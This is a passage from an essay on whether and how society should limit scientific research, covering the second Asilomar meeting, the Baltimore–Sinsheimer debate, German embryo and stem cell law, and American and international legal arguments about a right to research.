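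The meeting reached no common conclusion. After months of drafting, the participants published twenty-seven "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. Several called for limits on particular applications. One condemned biological weapons, and others dealt with mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the release of engineered organisms.

Laboratory containment, the main achievement of 1975, was of limited use for many of these problems. Farmers in the United States already spread engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres. Information is even harder to contain. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) describes Evo 2, an AI model of genetic sequences whose developers left out data on viruses that infect humans. Within a month of the model's publication,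 someone had put the data back and posted the result online.

The second Asilomar also had omissions. According to Cobb, there was no debate on altering human embryos and little on gain-of-function research (experiments expected to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease), even though the organisers had explicitly raised that topic.

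## Baltimore and Sinsheimer on limiting science, 1978

In spring 1978 *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published an issue on the limits of scientific inquiry, which Holton and Morison (1979) republished as the book *Limits of scientific inquiry*. Baltimore and Sinsheimer both contributed, and they disagreed about whether anyone should stop scientists from studying a subject because of how the findings might affect society. By then, neither was mainly concerned with laboratory accidents.

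Baltimore regretted that the argument had moved beyond safety. In 1974 he and his co-signers had asked only whether certain experiments were hazardous. Discussion soon turned to genetic engineering, meaning changes to human genes, and he thought the phrase had come to stand for whatever frightened people about technology. In his essay, which Dædalus reprinted in its anniversary issue, *50 years* (2005), he set safety aside and asked whether society should limit biology because new knowledge might endanger its "established or desired order."

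### Baltimore's argument

He answered that society should not control the direction of basic science, and that it could not do so with any precision if it tried. His reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can plan major discoveries, because they come from people and fields that nobody would have picked.
2. So nobody can mark off the research that would have to stop in order to prevent a particular discovery.
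3. Whoever decides what to stop will decide according to the dominant ideology.
4. Attempts to steer basic research disrupt much more of it than the part they target.
5. Society can therefore choose to have more science or less science, but it has no workable way to choose which science to have.

Baltimore's best example of an unplanned discovery, taken from Mahlon Hoagland, is the X-ray. Someone in the 1890s who wanted to help doctors see inside their patients would probably have paid medical researchers to shine bright lights through the skin. The solution came from a physicist who found a new kind of radiation. Baltimore's own field began in a similar way between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, when a few physicists, doctors, microbiologists and crystallographers decided, without being told to, that genes were the key to living things.

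These examples are successes picked out afterwards, like those that Sarewitz and his critics exchanged. They also concern the first step of a discovery, which is the hardest to foresee. Nobody could have planned Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, but once he had made it, anyone could see that better X-ray tubes would give better pictures of bones. A funder could have sped up the work on better tubes or refused to pay for it.

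Baltimore applied the point to ageing. Molecular biologists, he wrote, were experts on events that last milliseconds and struggled even with those that last minutes. They had only the vaguest hints about how a body changes over a lifetime, so the decisive clue might come from somebody studying vitamins, viruses or plants. A major advance might still happen if the government closed its institute for research on ageing, and only a shutdown of all research could rule one out.

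The later history of rapamycin, the drug from Easter Island soil, partly supports Baltimore. Neither the expedition that collected the soil nor the chemists who isolated the drug were studying ageing. But the researchers who reported in 2009 that rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice belonged to a testing programme at the National Institute on Aging. If Congress had closed the institute, someone else might have made the discovery, though probably later. Baltimore is right that closing an area cannot guarantee ignorance, but it could still delay the knowledge, which is enough for someone who only wants delay.

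### Ideology and forecasting

Baltimore supported his claim about ideology with the examples of Germany and Russia, which both had eugenics movements in the 1920s. After long debates, Germany adopted a theory of racial purification by selective breeding, while Russia accepted the Lamarckian principle that parents pass on characteristics they acquire during life. He called the results disastrous in both countries. The best-known figure in the Russian story is Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who drove genetics out of Soviet biology with Stalin's support. Baltimore did not mention Lysenko, but Sinsheimer named him as a warning to his own side.

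Both governments imposed an answer, so this history supports a narrower claim than Baltimore's premise. Baltimore objects that ideology "assumes answers, but science asks questions." A government that refuses to pay for research on easier ways to make bomb fuel isn't telling physicists what to believe about uranium. Baltimore also wrote that German scientists endorsed the racial theory along with the politicians, so leaving the choice to scientists would not necessarily have kept ideology out.

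Science for the People, the activist group that had written to the Asilomar meeting, made a demand that fits his premise better. Some of its Boston members argued that certain genetics research should stop because the findings might harm the relationships they thought a just society needed. They had already decided which findings they could accept. Baltimore called this form of the argument more pernicious than Sinsheimer's, with reason, because a society that suppresses unwelcome findings about people may keep basing its policies on mistakes.

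Baltimore also distrusted the forecasts behind such limits. Sinsheimer feared that successful research on ageing would strain society by making the population much older. Baltimore replied that this assumed a steady birth rate, and that if births fell further, people might welcome longer lives. Fertility has since dropped below replacement level in more than half the world's countries, so he was right to doubt the assumption.

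But Baltimore went too far when he called it nonsensical to think that present data could predict the future with any accuracy. Earlier in the same essay, he had predicted that within five years doctors might try to treat blood diseases by putting a normal gene into patients' bone marrow cells, and that changing the genes people pass on to their children was at least twenty years away. Martin Cline, an American blood specialist, tried the bone marrow treatment in 1980. The first children whose genes a scientist had edited as embryos were born in 2018. Baltimore could see roughly which techniques were coming and in what order. His criticism is fair if it applies only to predicting how a society will respond to a technique, which is much harder.

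Baltimore gave two other reasons why society should not limit research. He argued that societies need some upheaval to stay vital, and that new scientific ideas provide it. He also argued that when leaders suppress research, citizens conclude that the leaders fear the truth, which can lead to unrest and then to more repression. Both are good reasons not to let a state censor its scientists, but they are much weaker objections to a research council turning down a grant application.

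### How much disruption steering causes

Baltimore predicted that creative people would shun whole areas of science if officials judged and channelled their work there. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim that restrictions fail to produce the result their supporters want. If good scientists leave an area because of a restriction, the area will advance more slowly, which may be what its supporters hoped for. He could answer that scientists would leave a much larger area than anyone intended. That may be true, but his objection would then be that restrictions do too much, and he could no longer also say that they do nothing.

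The recombinant DNA rules provide some evidence on this. Baltimore (1992), in *On Doing Science in the Modern World*, recalled that the early guidelines virtually forbade biologists to make DNA copies of viruses and multiply them in bacteria. Baltimore, who mainly studied viruses, had helped design the guidelines and supported them, but he was very frustrated. The rules held back this line of basic research for several years, until a change at the end of the 1970s let him do the work in an ordinary laboratory. The controversy demoralised some biologists, as he had reported in 1978, but molecular biology kept advancing.

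The guidelines are also a counterexample to his claim that nobody can define the area to restrict. People can define it fairly precisely by its techniques or materials. A biologist knows whether she is putting a virus's genes into *E. coli*, and so does an inspector. Both would find it much harder to say whether her work on the timing of cell division was research on ageing, so a restriction on seeking a particular answer has no clear boundary.

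Baltimore applied his argument only to basic research. He wrote that his objections to limits fall away as work becomes more applied, and that society ought to restrain many technologies. He thought officials could stop the development of a particular sweetener, pesticide or weapon without disturbing much else. By 1981 he was separating research from technology by the experimental subject, counting work on mice as research and work on humans as technology. Sinsheimer thought it naive to expect a society to do the research and then hold back the technology.

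### Sinsheimer's grounds for restraint

Sinsheimer had set out his case in 1976 in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, published in Engineering and Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, where he headed the biology division. He expected other scientists to regard it as heresy. He admitted at the start that it might be wisest not to trust anyone with power over inquiry, since people from the Inquisition to Lysenko had probably shown how such power would be used. But free inquiry had won its privileges when science was weak, and he thought science's new strength justified reexamining them.

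In August 1976 the Hastings Center Report, a journal of bioethics, printed Sinsheimer's views beside opposing ones by Gerard Piel, the publisher of Scientific American. Baltimore cited this exchange, *Inquiring into Inquiry* (Sinsheimer and Piel, 1976), when he described Sinsheimer's position in 1978.

Sinsheimer's grounds for restraint become more controversial as the essay goes on. He starts with human dignity, arguing that researchers should not use people as a means to an end without their consent. He thought most scientists already accepted this limit, even though it prevents them from learning some things. He then turns to danger imposed on people who haven't agreed to it. Governments had already banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere for this reason. He thought recombinant DNA might be worse than fallout in one respect, because living organisms reproduce and nobody could be sure of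 getting them back.

When he discussed cost, he turned from how scientists work to what they want to know. His example was spending $100 billion to land a man on Mars, which he could not justify by its benefit to science. He wrote that it is a political decision whether such knowledge is worth the money, people and time it takes, and that scientists should take part in that decision as citizens aware of competing needs.

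His last ground is that some knowledge would do more harm than good even if it were cheap and safe to acquire. Most people would accept the other three grounds, at least in principle, but even he hesitated over this one, admitting that "we are not wise enough to know what we do not want to know." He expected few such cases.

Baltimore ended his essay with a passage by Lewis Thomas, the president of a New York cancer centre, who thought it would be unnatural for a species as curious as ours to suppress its questions. Sinsheimer had already written that curiosity is not necessarily the highest virtue. Thomas's passage is a good defence of asking questions in general, but Sinsheimer was interested in which questions to fund and which to take up first, and the passage doesn't help with those choices.

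Baltimore and Sinsheimer disagree mainly about what happens after a discovery. Scientists traditionally held that their job was to make discoveries and that society should decide how to use them. Sinsheimer called this "very largely a cop-out." In a free-enterprise society, he argued, somebody will develop anything that gives pleasure, makes a profit or seems to strengthen national defence. Preventing this would take controls so extensive that people would dislike living under them and science would suffer too. If society can't hold back the application, it can intervene only in the research.

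One of Sinsheimer's own examples later weakened his argument. He cited fluorocarbon propellants, the gases in spray cans, as a case where people had interfered with nature before they could predict the result. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of them in aerosols. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit fluorocarbons much more widely because they damage the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. Society stopped using these products even though they were profitable and popular. It helped that manufacturers could find substitutes and that spray cans were not essential to any military.

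### The power to predict and the power to avert

Sinsheimer wanted scientists to keep their ability to predict harm in some proportion to their ability to avert it. He asked what use it was to predict the effects of an untreatable genetic defect, or the approximate date of an earthquake whose damage nobody could reduce. He also wanted better predictions of new technologies' effects before people used them on a large scale. Later writers proposed something similar, called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

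The earthquake example is weak. Even an approximate date would let a city strengthen its schools and move people out of its worst buildings, so the prediction would help avert harm. His genetic example is stronger. Doctors can test for the gene that causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, but they have no cure, and most people at risk choose not to take the test. They seem to agree with Sinsheimer that such knowledge can be unwelcome. But others use the test to plan their lives or decide whether to have children, and a ban would take that choice away.

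A more general difficulty with his rule is that scientists often have to understand a danger before they can do anything about it. Researchers who want to switch off the Huntington's gene need to know which gene it is, and once they know that, someone can build the test. There may therefore be an unavoidable period when people can predict the disease but not treat it. The rule works best when the protective research can go ahead without the dangerous research, but Sinsheimer gives no method for telling when it can.

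### His four examples

Sinsheimer named four kinds of research that he expected to do more harm than good, though he allowed that these might be personal quirks. One was the attempt to contact intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. He thought people would be devastated to learn of creatures as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, and that science would suffer most, since someone would already know the answers. Another was research on ageing meant to keep people young as long as possible. He did not object to relieving the infirmities of old age.

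The other two were easier ways of separating isotopes and a simple way of choosing a child's sex. Baltimore's essay discusses extraterrestrials and ageing but not these two. They are closer to technology than to basic science, so he could have agreed to restrict both without giving up his argument. Later events have also tested these two examples better than the ones he discusses.

Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs use, so engineers have to raise the proportion. Sinsheimer predicted that research on cheaper ways to do this would make electricity slightly cheaper and bombs much easier to build. He was largely right. The gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes, uses a small fraction of the power older plants needed. In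 the mid-1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

But engineers had worked out the basic centrifuge by about 1960. Had physicists followed Sinsheimer's advice in 1976, they would have been too late to stop the method from spreading, though they might have prevented later improvements. Governments would have had to recognise the danger in the 1950s, when few people outside the weapons programmes were in a position to object.

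Sinsheimer predicted that the ability to choose a child's sex would bring some benefit to livestock farmers and could create a major imbalance between boys and girls. Both happened. In the 1980s American government scientists learned to sort animal sperm by sex, and many dairy farmers now use the method to get female calves. Normally about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. The figure reached about 116 in South Korea around 1990 and nearly 120 in China in the 2000s.

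The imbalance arose because parents learned the sex of the fetus from ultrasound scans and aborted girls, a method Sinsheimer had not named. Doctors had developed these scans in the 1950s to examine tumours and pregnancies, adapting equipment that engineers used to find flaws in metal. Halting research on sex selection would not have stopped this work, so although Sinsheimer was right about the harm, Baltimore was right that closing the obvious area of research could not have prevented it.

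Attempts to control the application did not work well either. India and China forbade doctors to use scans to tell parents the sex of a fetus, but the imbalance in the sex ratio at birth persisted for many years. This is the weakness Sinsheimer saw in relying on society to restrain technology. In South Korea the ratio returned to normal by the late 2000s, probably more because attitudes to daughters changed than because of the law. Societies sometimes adjust without scientists or regulators arranging it, though in South Korea this took about two decades.

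### Speed and order

In *The Presumptions of Science*, Sinsheimer (1978) discussed forbidden knowledge, which is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. He preferred to call it "inopportune", meaning that it could be harmful at one stage of a society's development and acceptable at another. He wrote that restraint "can mean guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition", and that human affairs have their own speed, so inquiry should not get too far ahead of people's understanding of its consequences.

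He compared this with an embryo, which survives only if the information in its genes is expressed in an orderly pattern. He suggested that people may likewise need to acquire knowledge of the universe in a measured order. The comparison explains what he feared, but it offers little guidance, because the embryo's sequence was shaped by natural selection over countless generations in which embryos that developed wrongly died. Human society discovers nuclear fission only once, so nobody has a tested sequence to compare it with.

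He had better support for the claim that the order of discoveries can change. In 1976 he pointed out that the order depends on what scientists feel inspired to do as well as on the available facts and techniques, so science does not follow one inevitable path. Baltimore's account of how molecular biology began, with a few people following their curiosity and sense of timing, implies the same thing.

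Baltimore also accepted that knowledge could conceivably accumulate so fast that society would want to slow science down. In that case, he proposed cutting the overall resources for fundamental biology rather than targeting particular areas of research. Both men would therefore allow society to slow science, but they disagreed about whether it should slow some research more than the rest.

Slowing all research does not do what Sinsheimer wanted. Suppose biologists working at their present speed will learn to make a dangerous germ in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen. If a funder halves the speed of all biology, the germ arrives in twenty years and the vaccine in thirty. Society gains ten years to prepare in other ways, such as passing laws and training doctors, but it is then exposed to the germ without a vaccine for ten years instead of five. Delaying only the work on the germ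 by five years would close the gap, provided the vaccine didn't depend on that work and someone could identify the work in advance, which Baltimore would doubt.

Sinsheimer did not want government to plan science in general. In an afterthought to his 1976 essay, he warned that planning tends to spread from one part of society to the next, and that a fully planned society would have to channel science too, because science is the source of change. Like Polanyi, he thought science needed spontaneity, and he hoped scientists would help define the narrow conditions under which it could survive alongside planning.

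### Whether a budget can set pace alone

Baltimore's way of slowing science assumes that a funder can cut total spending without choosing between subjects. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had examined how such choices are made in a 1963 essay, "Criteria for Scientific Choice." He began by asking whether a field is ready for progress and whether the people in it are competent, questions that the field's own members can answer best. He called these internal criteria and thought they were not enough, because almost every field looks worthwhile to the people working in it.

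Weinberg's external criteria measure a field's value to people outside it. Technological merit is its usefulness for practical ends, social merit is its contribution to human welfare and values, and scientific merit is how much it contributes to neighbouring sciences and illuminates them. Of the several fields he judged by these criteria, he rated molecular biology very highly and sending people into space poorly. In his view, choosing between fields requires judgment from outside them. Sinsheimer's doubts about Mars are an application of the same criteria.

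Cutting every field's funding by the same proportion can still harm some fields more than others. For example, three fields, A, B and C, might receive 40, 30 and 30 units of money a year. Field B depends on a single instrument, such as a particle accelerator, that needs at least 30 units a year to run. If the government cuts each field's funding by a fifth, B receives only 24 units and can no longer run the instrument.

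| Field | Before the cut | Every field loses 20% | The funder keeps B open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 28.6 |
| B | 30 | 24, and B closes | 30 |
| C | 30 | 24 | 21.4 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The uniform cut shrinks A and C and ends research in B. The government meant to change only the pace of science, but it has also changed the direction. It must then decide what to do with B's 24 units, which B cannot use. To save B, it must take the money from A and C, cutting each by nearly 29 per cent. Either way, somebody has decided whether research in B should continue.

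The result depends on the kind of cost. If the 30 units were the price of a one-time instrument purchase, and the funder let B save, B could buy the instrument after fifteen months instead of twelve. The cut would delay B without closing it, as Baltimore supposed in his formula. Fields that need only benches, chemicals and students can also shrink a little at a time. Baltimore noted that molecular biology was cheap compared with "big science", which may be one reason he found a nonselective brake easy to imagine.

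Equal treatment also favours fields that already exist. If a new field D appears while the shares of A, B and C are fixed, it gets nothing, however promising it is. Molecular biology was in that position in the late 1930s, when it needed funders willing to depart from the existing shares.

Baltimore believed that the United States had applied a nonselective brake in the late 1960s, so that by 1978 it was doing less basic research, measured in constant dollars, than before. But the cuts were uneven. Holmfeld (1978), who worked on science policy for a committee of the House of Representatives, described the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military appropriations act, which barred the use of defence money for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function." This rule could end a mathematician's defence grant but did not affect a biologist's health grant.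 Soon afterwards the War on Cancer, a large federal programme that began in 1971, directed new money towards one disease.

The amendment was a selective rule, and its effects also support one of Baltimore's premises. Holmfeld wrote that it was no longer in force by 1978 but had left a lasting and inhibiting effect on the Defense Department's basic research.

### A narrower reading of Baltimore

Baltimore wrote that it would be naive to think science has no direction at all, because people make many crucial decisions about its general direction by controlling resources. So his best defence is that he may have objected only to society choosing among the questions within a field. On this reading, society could decide to spend more on biology and less on physics, and leave biologists to decide what to do with their share.

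This reading fits the history of Baltimore's own field, molecular biology. He acknowledged that most of its money came from agencies concerned with health. The public had chosen health as a goal, and within that goal scientists had chosen to study DNA. In his 1992 lecture he similarly described the National Institutes of Health as a goal-oriented agency whose policies scientists had largely controlled until the late 1960s. He noted that it was by then funding much more basic research than the National Science Foundation, which Bush had designed for that purpose. The reading is also consistent with the budget example, because closing field B is a choice between fields.

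This does not fit everything Baltimore wrote. He rejected "trying to halt one area and advance another", and his main example of an area society should leave alone was ageing, which had its own federal institute. If society may choose between fields, Congress may close that institute and spend the money on fertility, which is roughly what Sinsheimer wanted. Baltimore could still object that closing it would not stop every advance in the study of ageing, but he could not say that Congress had overstepped.

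The defence also depends on what counts as a field. Congress saw ageing research as a field, a molecular biologist saw it as a set of questions within biology, and the ageing institute might see the study of lifespan in worms as a field of its own. Each level of government and science can describe the choices made above it as choices between fields, and those made below it as choices that belong to specialists.

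The philosophy article *Ought Research to be Unrestricted?* offers a compromise that depends less on where the boundaries fall. Its main example is research on whether genes determine IQ, which could have social consequences and whose results could be affected by scientists' own prejudices. It considers adequate safeguards impossible but accepts that relatively autonomous bodies in charge of state funding could discourage research that seems likely to do harm. Such a body would stand between politicians and scientists, so a government could not simply impose its ideology. But the body could not stop research that someone else was willing to fund, and its members would need to be independent of the scientists whose applications they judged. Sinsheimer's 1976 essay names no body to decide which knowledge is inopportune, and until someone proposes one, Baltimore's worry about whose ideology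 it would follow remains unanswered.

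## Bans on embryo and cloning research, and the legal right to do research

A constitution can give scientists some protection against the ideological control that Baltimore feared. Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares that art, science, research and teaching are free. But the Embryo Protection Act, which parliament passed in 1990, forbids using a human embryo for any purpose that does not help to preserve it, and a scientist who takes one apart to study it can go to prison for up to three years. The act treats a fertilised egg as an embryo from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. It also forbids fertilising eggs for research, altering the genes a person passes on, and making human clones.

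### How the German ban fits the constitution

The text of the Basic Law protects research more strongly than ordinary speech. Article 5 lets general laws limit what people say, for instance to protect young people or someone's honour, but its paragraph on research has no such clause. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that only other parts of the constitution can limit this freedom. To restrict research, Parliament therefore has to name a value that the constitution also protects, and it can go no further than that value requires. It can't ban an experiment merely because most voters find it distasteful. Until 2002 the Basic Law did not mention animals, which made strict limits on animal experiments hard to defend in court. Parliament amended it that year to make animal protection a goal of the state.

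Defenders of the embryo ban cite the protection of human dignity in Article 1 and the right to life in Article 2. The court applied both to the unborn in its abortion judgments of 1975 and 1993, but those cases concerned pregnancies, and it has never ruled on an embryo in a laboratory dish. The court holds that nothing can outweigh dignity, so if a five-day-old embryo has dignity, parliament must forbid researchers to destroy it. If the embryo has only a claim to life that grows stronger as it develops, parliament may weigh that claim against the benefits of research.

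The two views differ on surplus embryos, which are left over when a couple's fertility treatment ends. Under German law, a clinic may let them die but may not give them to researchers. Someone who believes that embryos have dignity can defend this ban, since we don't experiment on dying patients without their consent either. The ban is hard to defend on the other view, because the embryo gains nothing from it. The Netherlands permits research on surplus embryos, and in April 2026 its parliament considered a bill that would also let scientists create embryos for research, according to The Catholic Herald's *Dutch lawmakers consider bill allowing embryos from same-sex couples* (2026). Unless the German court rules otherwise, the Basic Law probably permits the German ban but doesn't require it.

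This ban rests on a moral objection to the act of research. People who think it wrong to destroy an embryo may welcome the same knowledge from mice or ultrasound scans. Other critics fear the results. Bartram, writing for a group critical of genetic engineering, complains in *Keimbahneingriffe made in Germany?* that scientists want embryos to assess the risks of altering inherited genes but leave out the risks to society. Unlike the objection to destroying embryos, Bartram's would still apply if researchers found a way to develop such alterations without them.

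### Imported stem cells

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can turn into any type of cell in the body and go on dividing for decades, so one destroyed embryo can supply laboratories worldwide with a "line" of identical cells. American scientists made the first human lines in 1998. The 1990 act prevented German scientists from making their own lines but did not cover importing them.

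Parliament settled the matter in 2002 with the Stem Cell Act, which generally bans importing human embryonic stem cells but allows exceptions for research. An applicant has to show that the project pursues an important scientific aim, that researchers have clarified the question as far as possible in other systems, such as animal cells, and that they probably can't answer it without these cells. A commission of nine experts in biology, medicine, ethics and theology, known as ZES, reviews each application. Its *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026) reports that the authorities had issued 212 permits by the end of 2025. The commission supported all eleven applications it considered in 2025.

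Permits are therefore less of an obstacle than the cut-off date for embryonic stem cell lines. Scientists in Germany may use only lines made before that date, which was originally 1 January 2002. In 2008 parliament moved it to 1 May 2007, where it has stayed. In 2025 a company in Hamburg received permission to study Huntington's disease with nerve cells from an American line called RUES2, which the original date would have ruled out. A German–Israeli project the same year could not use a line first described in 2010. Most projects manage with the lines from 1998. The date causes more trouble for people who study the earliest stages of development or want to make treatments, because newer lines suit both purposes better.

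The date is supposed to ensure that German demand never causes anyone abroad to destroy an embryo. ZES calls it useless because scientists elsewhere made hundreds of new lines anyway, but they might have made more without the date. The commission's stronger evidence is that scientists published 726 new lines between 2006 and 2010 but only 72 between 2021 and 2025, because the existing lines are enough to study most questions. German demand is unlikely to reverse that trend, and a German scientist who encouraged someone abroad to destroy an embryo would already risk prosecution under the 1990 act. Some people may still object to benefiting from a wrong, even when their refusal saves no embryo, but the law cannot consistently rest on that objection because it accepts cells from embryos destroyed in 2006.

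The Stem Cell Act also allows these cells only for research. A team in Munich is testing insulin-producing cells, made from one of the 1998 lines, as a treatment for type 1 diabetes. If the treatment works, it will be illegal to manufacture it from embryonic stem cells in Germany. The law roughly follows Baltimore's division between research and application. The result is odd because people object to the destruction of the embryo, which happened in 1998, and treating patients with descendants of the same cells would destroy no more embryos.

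### Proposals for reform

In 2019 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called for a modern law on reproductive medicine, and in 2021 it called for Germany to reassess the protection of embryos outside the body. The federal government summarised the debate in a report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2025), which mentioned a 2023 survey of 2,500 people by the German Stem Cell Network. A clear majority viewed research on stem cells and surplus embryos favourably. The network represents stem cell researchers, so an independent survey would be more convincing.

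In August 2024, the German research ministry (BMBF) linked greater openness to technology with prosperity, strategic independence and the freedom of science in its *Offensive für Technologieoffenheit*. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then the minister, wanted to allow more research on embryos and stem cells because she thought the law had not kept up with progress in cell biology (*Ministerin will mehr Forschung an Embryonen und Stammzellen*). Her party left the government that November.

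The next government planned an Innovation Freedom Act. According to a parliamentary question that the Bundesregierung (2025) answered in December, the cabinet had placed it among measures mostly due by the end of the second quarter. In May 2026, Germany's main research organisations wrote to the new minister, Dorothee Bär, to ask for up-to-date rules on embryonic stem cells (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, *Innovationsfreiheitsgesetz*, 2026). They were asking for less than Stark-Watzinger had wanted. Their entry in parliament's lobbying register lists only the Stem Cell Act as the law to change (Lobbyregister, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung*, 2026). People who object to destroying embryos would be easier to win over to this proposal, since new rules on imported stem cell lines need not involve destroying any embryos in Germany.

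### Research and speech in American law

The United States Constitution does not mention research. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this protection covers a scientist's experiments. After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, a federal bioethics commission asked the lawyer Lori Andrews what the Constitution would allow. In *The Current and Future Legal Status of Cloning*, Andrews listed a right to scientific inquiry among the constitutional concerns, along with the right to make reproductive decisions and the limits of federal power over commerce. Congress enacted none of the cloning bills that followed Dolly's birth, so no scientist has had a federal cloning ban to challenge (The New Atlantis, 2015).

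In 1977, the legal scholar John Robertson argued that the First Amendment must protect research because research is a precondition of speech. A state can't forbid an article about how embryos develop, but if it could forbid the experiments, it could keep the article from ever being written, and the author's freedom to publish would mean little.

If so, the courts' distinction between two kinds of rule on speech would apply to science. Courts accept rules on time, place and manner, such as a ban on loudspeakers in residential streets at midnight, if they serve a significant public interest, apply whatever the message, and leave people other ways to communicate. Courts strike down rules on content, such as a ban on criticizing the mayor, unless they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. In science, a requirement to work in a sealed laboratory is an incidental restriction, like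 the loudspeaker ban, while a ban on asking whether genes affect intelligence regulates content.

The analogy between research and speech fails because an experiment is also an action. Speech mostly does harm through what listeners come to believe or do, and other people have a chance to answer it. An escaped virus infects people whatever they believe, and argument cannot restore a destroyed embryo. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1965, when an American who wanted to visit Cuba claimed that a travel ban stopped him from informing himself. The justices replied that almost any restriction on action reduces the flow of information. They pointed out that keeping trespassers out of the White House limits what people can learn about how the country is run, yet nobody has a constitutional right to enter for that reason.

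In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. Burning the card expressed an opinion, but the government had an important reason to preserve draft cards that had nothing to do with suppressing that opinion. This suggests testing a restriction on research by asking whether the government would still object to the act if nobody learned anything from it. The German rule passes, since it forbids selling an embryo as well as studying one. A law would fail if it forbade geneticists to compare test scores with DNA records they already held lawfully, on the grounds that the public might draw ugly conclusions. The speech analogy is therefore strong for surveys, theory and the analysis of existing data, but weak for experiments on embryos or germs.

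The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had reached a similar position before the recombinant DNA controversy. In *The Freedoms and the Control of Science*, Lederberg (1972) wrote that nobody could deliberately reduce human knowledge without controlling thought and speech, which he found repugnant. But he denied that scientists deserve any special privilege to endanger the people they experiment on or invade their privacy, and even welcomed stricter standards for experiments than for other dealings between people.

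### The right in the UN covenant

International law also includes a right to research. Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments "to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity." Germany has ratified the covenant, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

In a 2020 general comment, the UN committee that monitors the covenant interpreted the freedom to include protecting researchers from undue influence on their judgment, letting autonomous institutions define the aims and methods of research, and letting scientists work with colleagues abroad. It also includes a scientist's right to question the ethics of a project and withdraw from it. A government may limit the freedom only by law, for the general welfare, and in proportion to the limit's purpose. The committee places a strict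 burden of justification on governments that limit the content of research. This resembles the American distinction between rules on the content of speech and other rules on speech, although the committee applies it to research directly.

A general comment is not binding, and it doesn't define "embryo". When a couple complained that Italian law kept them from donating embryos to research, the committee declared that part of their case inadmissible. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a different treaty, did rule on the Italian ban in 2015. An Italian woman wanted to donate five frozen embryos after her partner died, and the court ruled against her, largely because European countries disagree so much about embryos that each may decide for itself. Such a treaty can require a government to state and defend its reasons, but it won't settle a moral dispute among the governments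 that signed it.

### Five problems with forbidding science by law

Even when a government is allowed to ban a kind of research, it still has to write a law that works. In *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Lynda Pope listed five difficulties: national laws can't be enforced across borders, legal definitions are imprecise, nobody can predict what a ban will prevent, legislatures are slow to correct mistakes, and politics distorts their decisions. They would rather rely on professional norms, codes of conduct, limits on publication, and standards that scientists adopt voluntarily.

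Their best evidence of imprecision comes from the rush to ban cloning. Legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills containing at least 14 different definitions of cloning, some of which would have covered identical twins. Knowles (2012), in *Science Policy and the Law*, notes that identical twins are natural human clones, so a bill that bans making a person with the same genes as somebody else has to exclude them explicitly. A drafter can avoid the problem by naming a method. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cloning* describes the usual one, which is to move the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, which then grows into an embryo almost genetically identical to the nucleus donor. But a ban on that method misses others. In 1993 researchers at George Washington University separated the cells of 17 human embryos and obtained 48 embryos. According to Bonnicksen (2009), in *Ethical and Policy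 Issues in Human Embryo Twinning*, people called this both twinning and cloning.

Better drafting would have protected the twins, but drafters can't anticipate new techniques. The German act defines an embryo as a fertilised egg, and lawyers have argued over whether that includes a cloned embryo, which is made without fertilisation. When parliament passed the act, nobody had used human cells to make gastruloids, clusters of stem cells that imitate part of an embryo's early development. The University of Freiburg received permission to grow gastruloids in 2025.

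Germany's restrictions also affect its scientists' work with colleagues abroad. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, described German partners in a European project who stayed away from foreign laboratories using newer stem cell lines because they feared prosecution when they came home. At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, Jan Ellenberg's group has a microscope technique that attracts international interest. The German federal government reports that scientists in Germany may not help colleagues abroad apply it to human embryos, even where the work is legal, and that foreign scientists have turned down German posts because of the restrictions. The law restrains people in Germany quite effectively but does little to prevent the knowledge from being produced, since scientists in Britain or the Netherlands can do the experiments.

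Whether that counts as failure depends on why people object to the research. If Germans feared how knowledge about embryos might be used, a ban would achieve almost nothing once British researchers had published that knowledge. But people who think it wrong to destroy embryos can reasonably want their own country to abstain, whatever others do. Research abroad is therefore a serious problem for bans meant to keep something unknown, but much less of a problem for bans meant to keep a country from taking part.

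The results of research are unpredictable, which affects every kind of ban. Lederberg gave the example of mustard gas, a First World War weapon that doctors later used against cancer and geneticists used as a research tool. He also noted that people recognised the genetic dangers of radiation only because Hermann Muller had done esoteric experiments with fruit flies. A ban can therefore keep people from discovering a danger as well as creating one.

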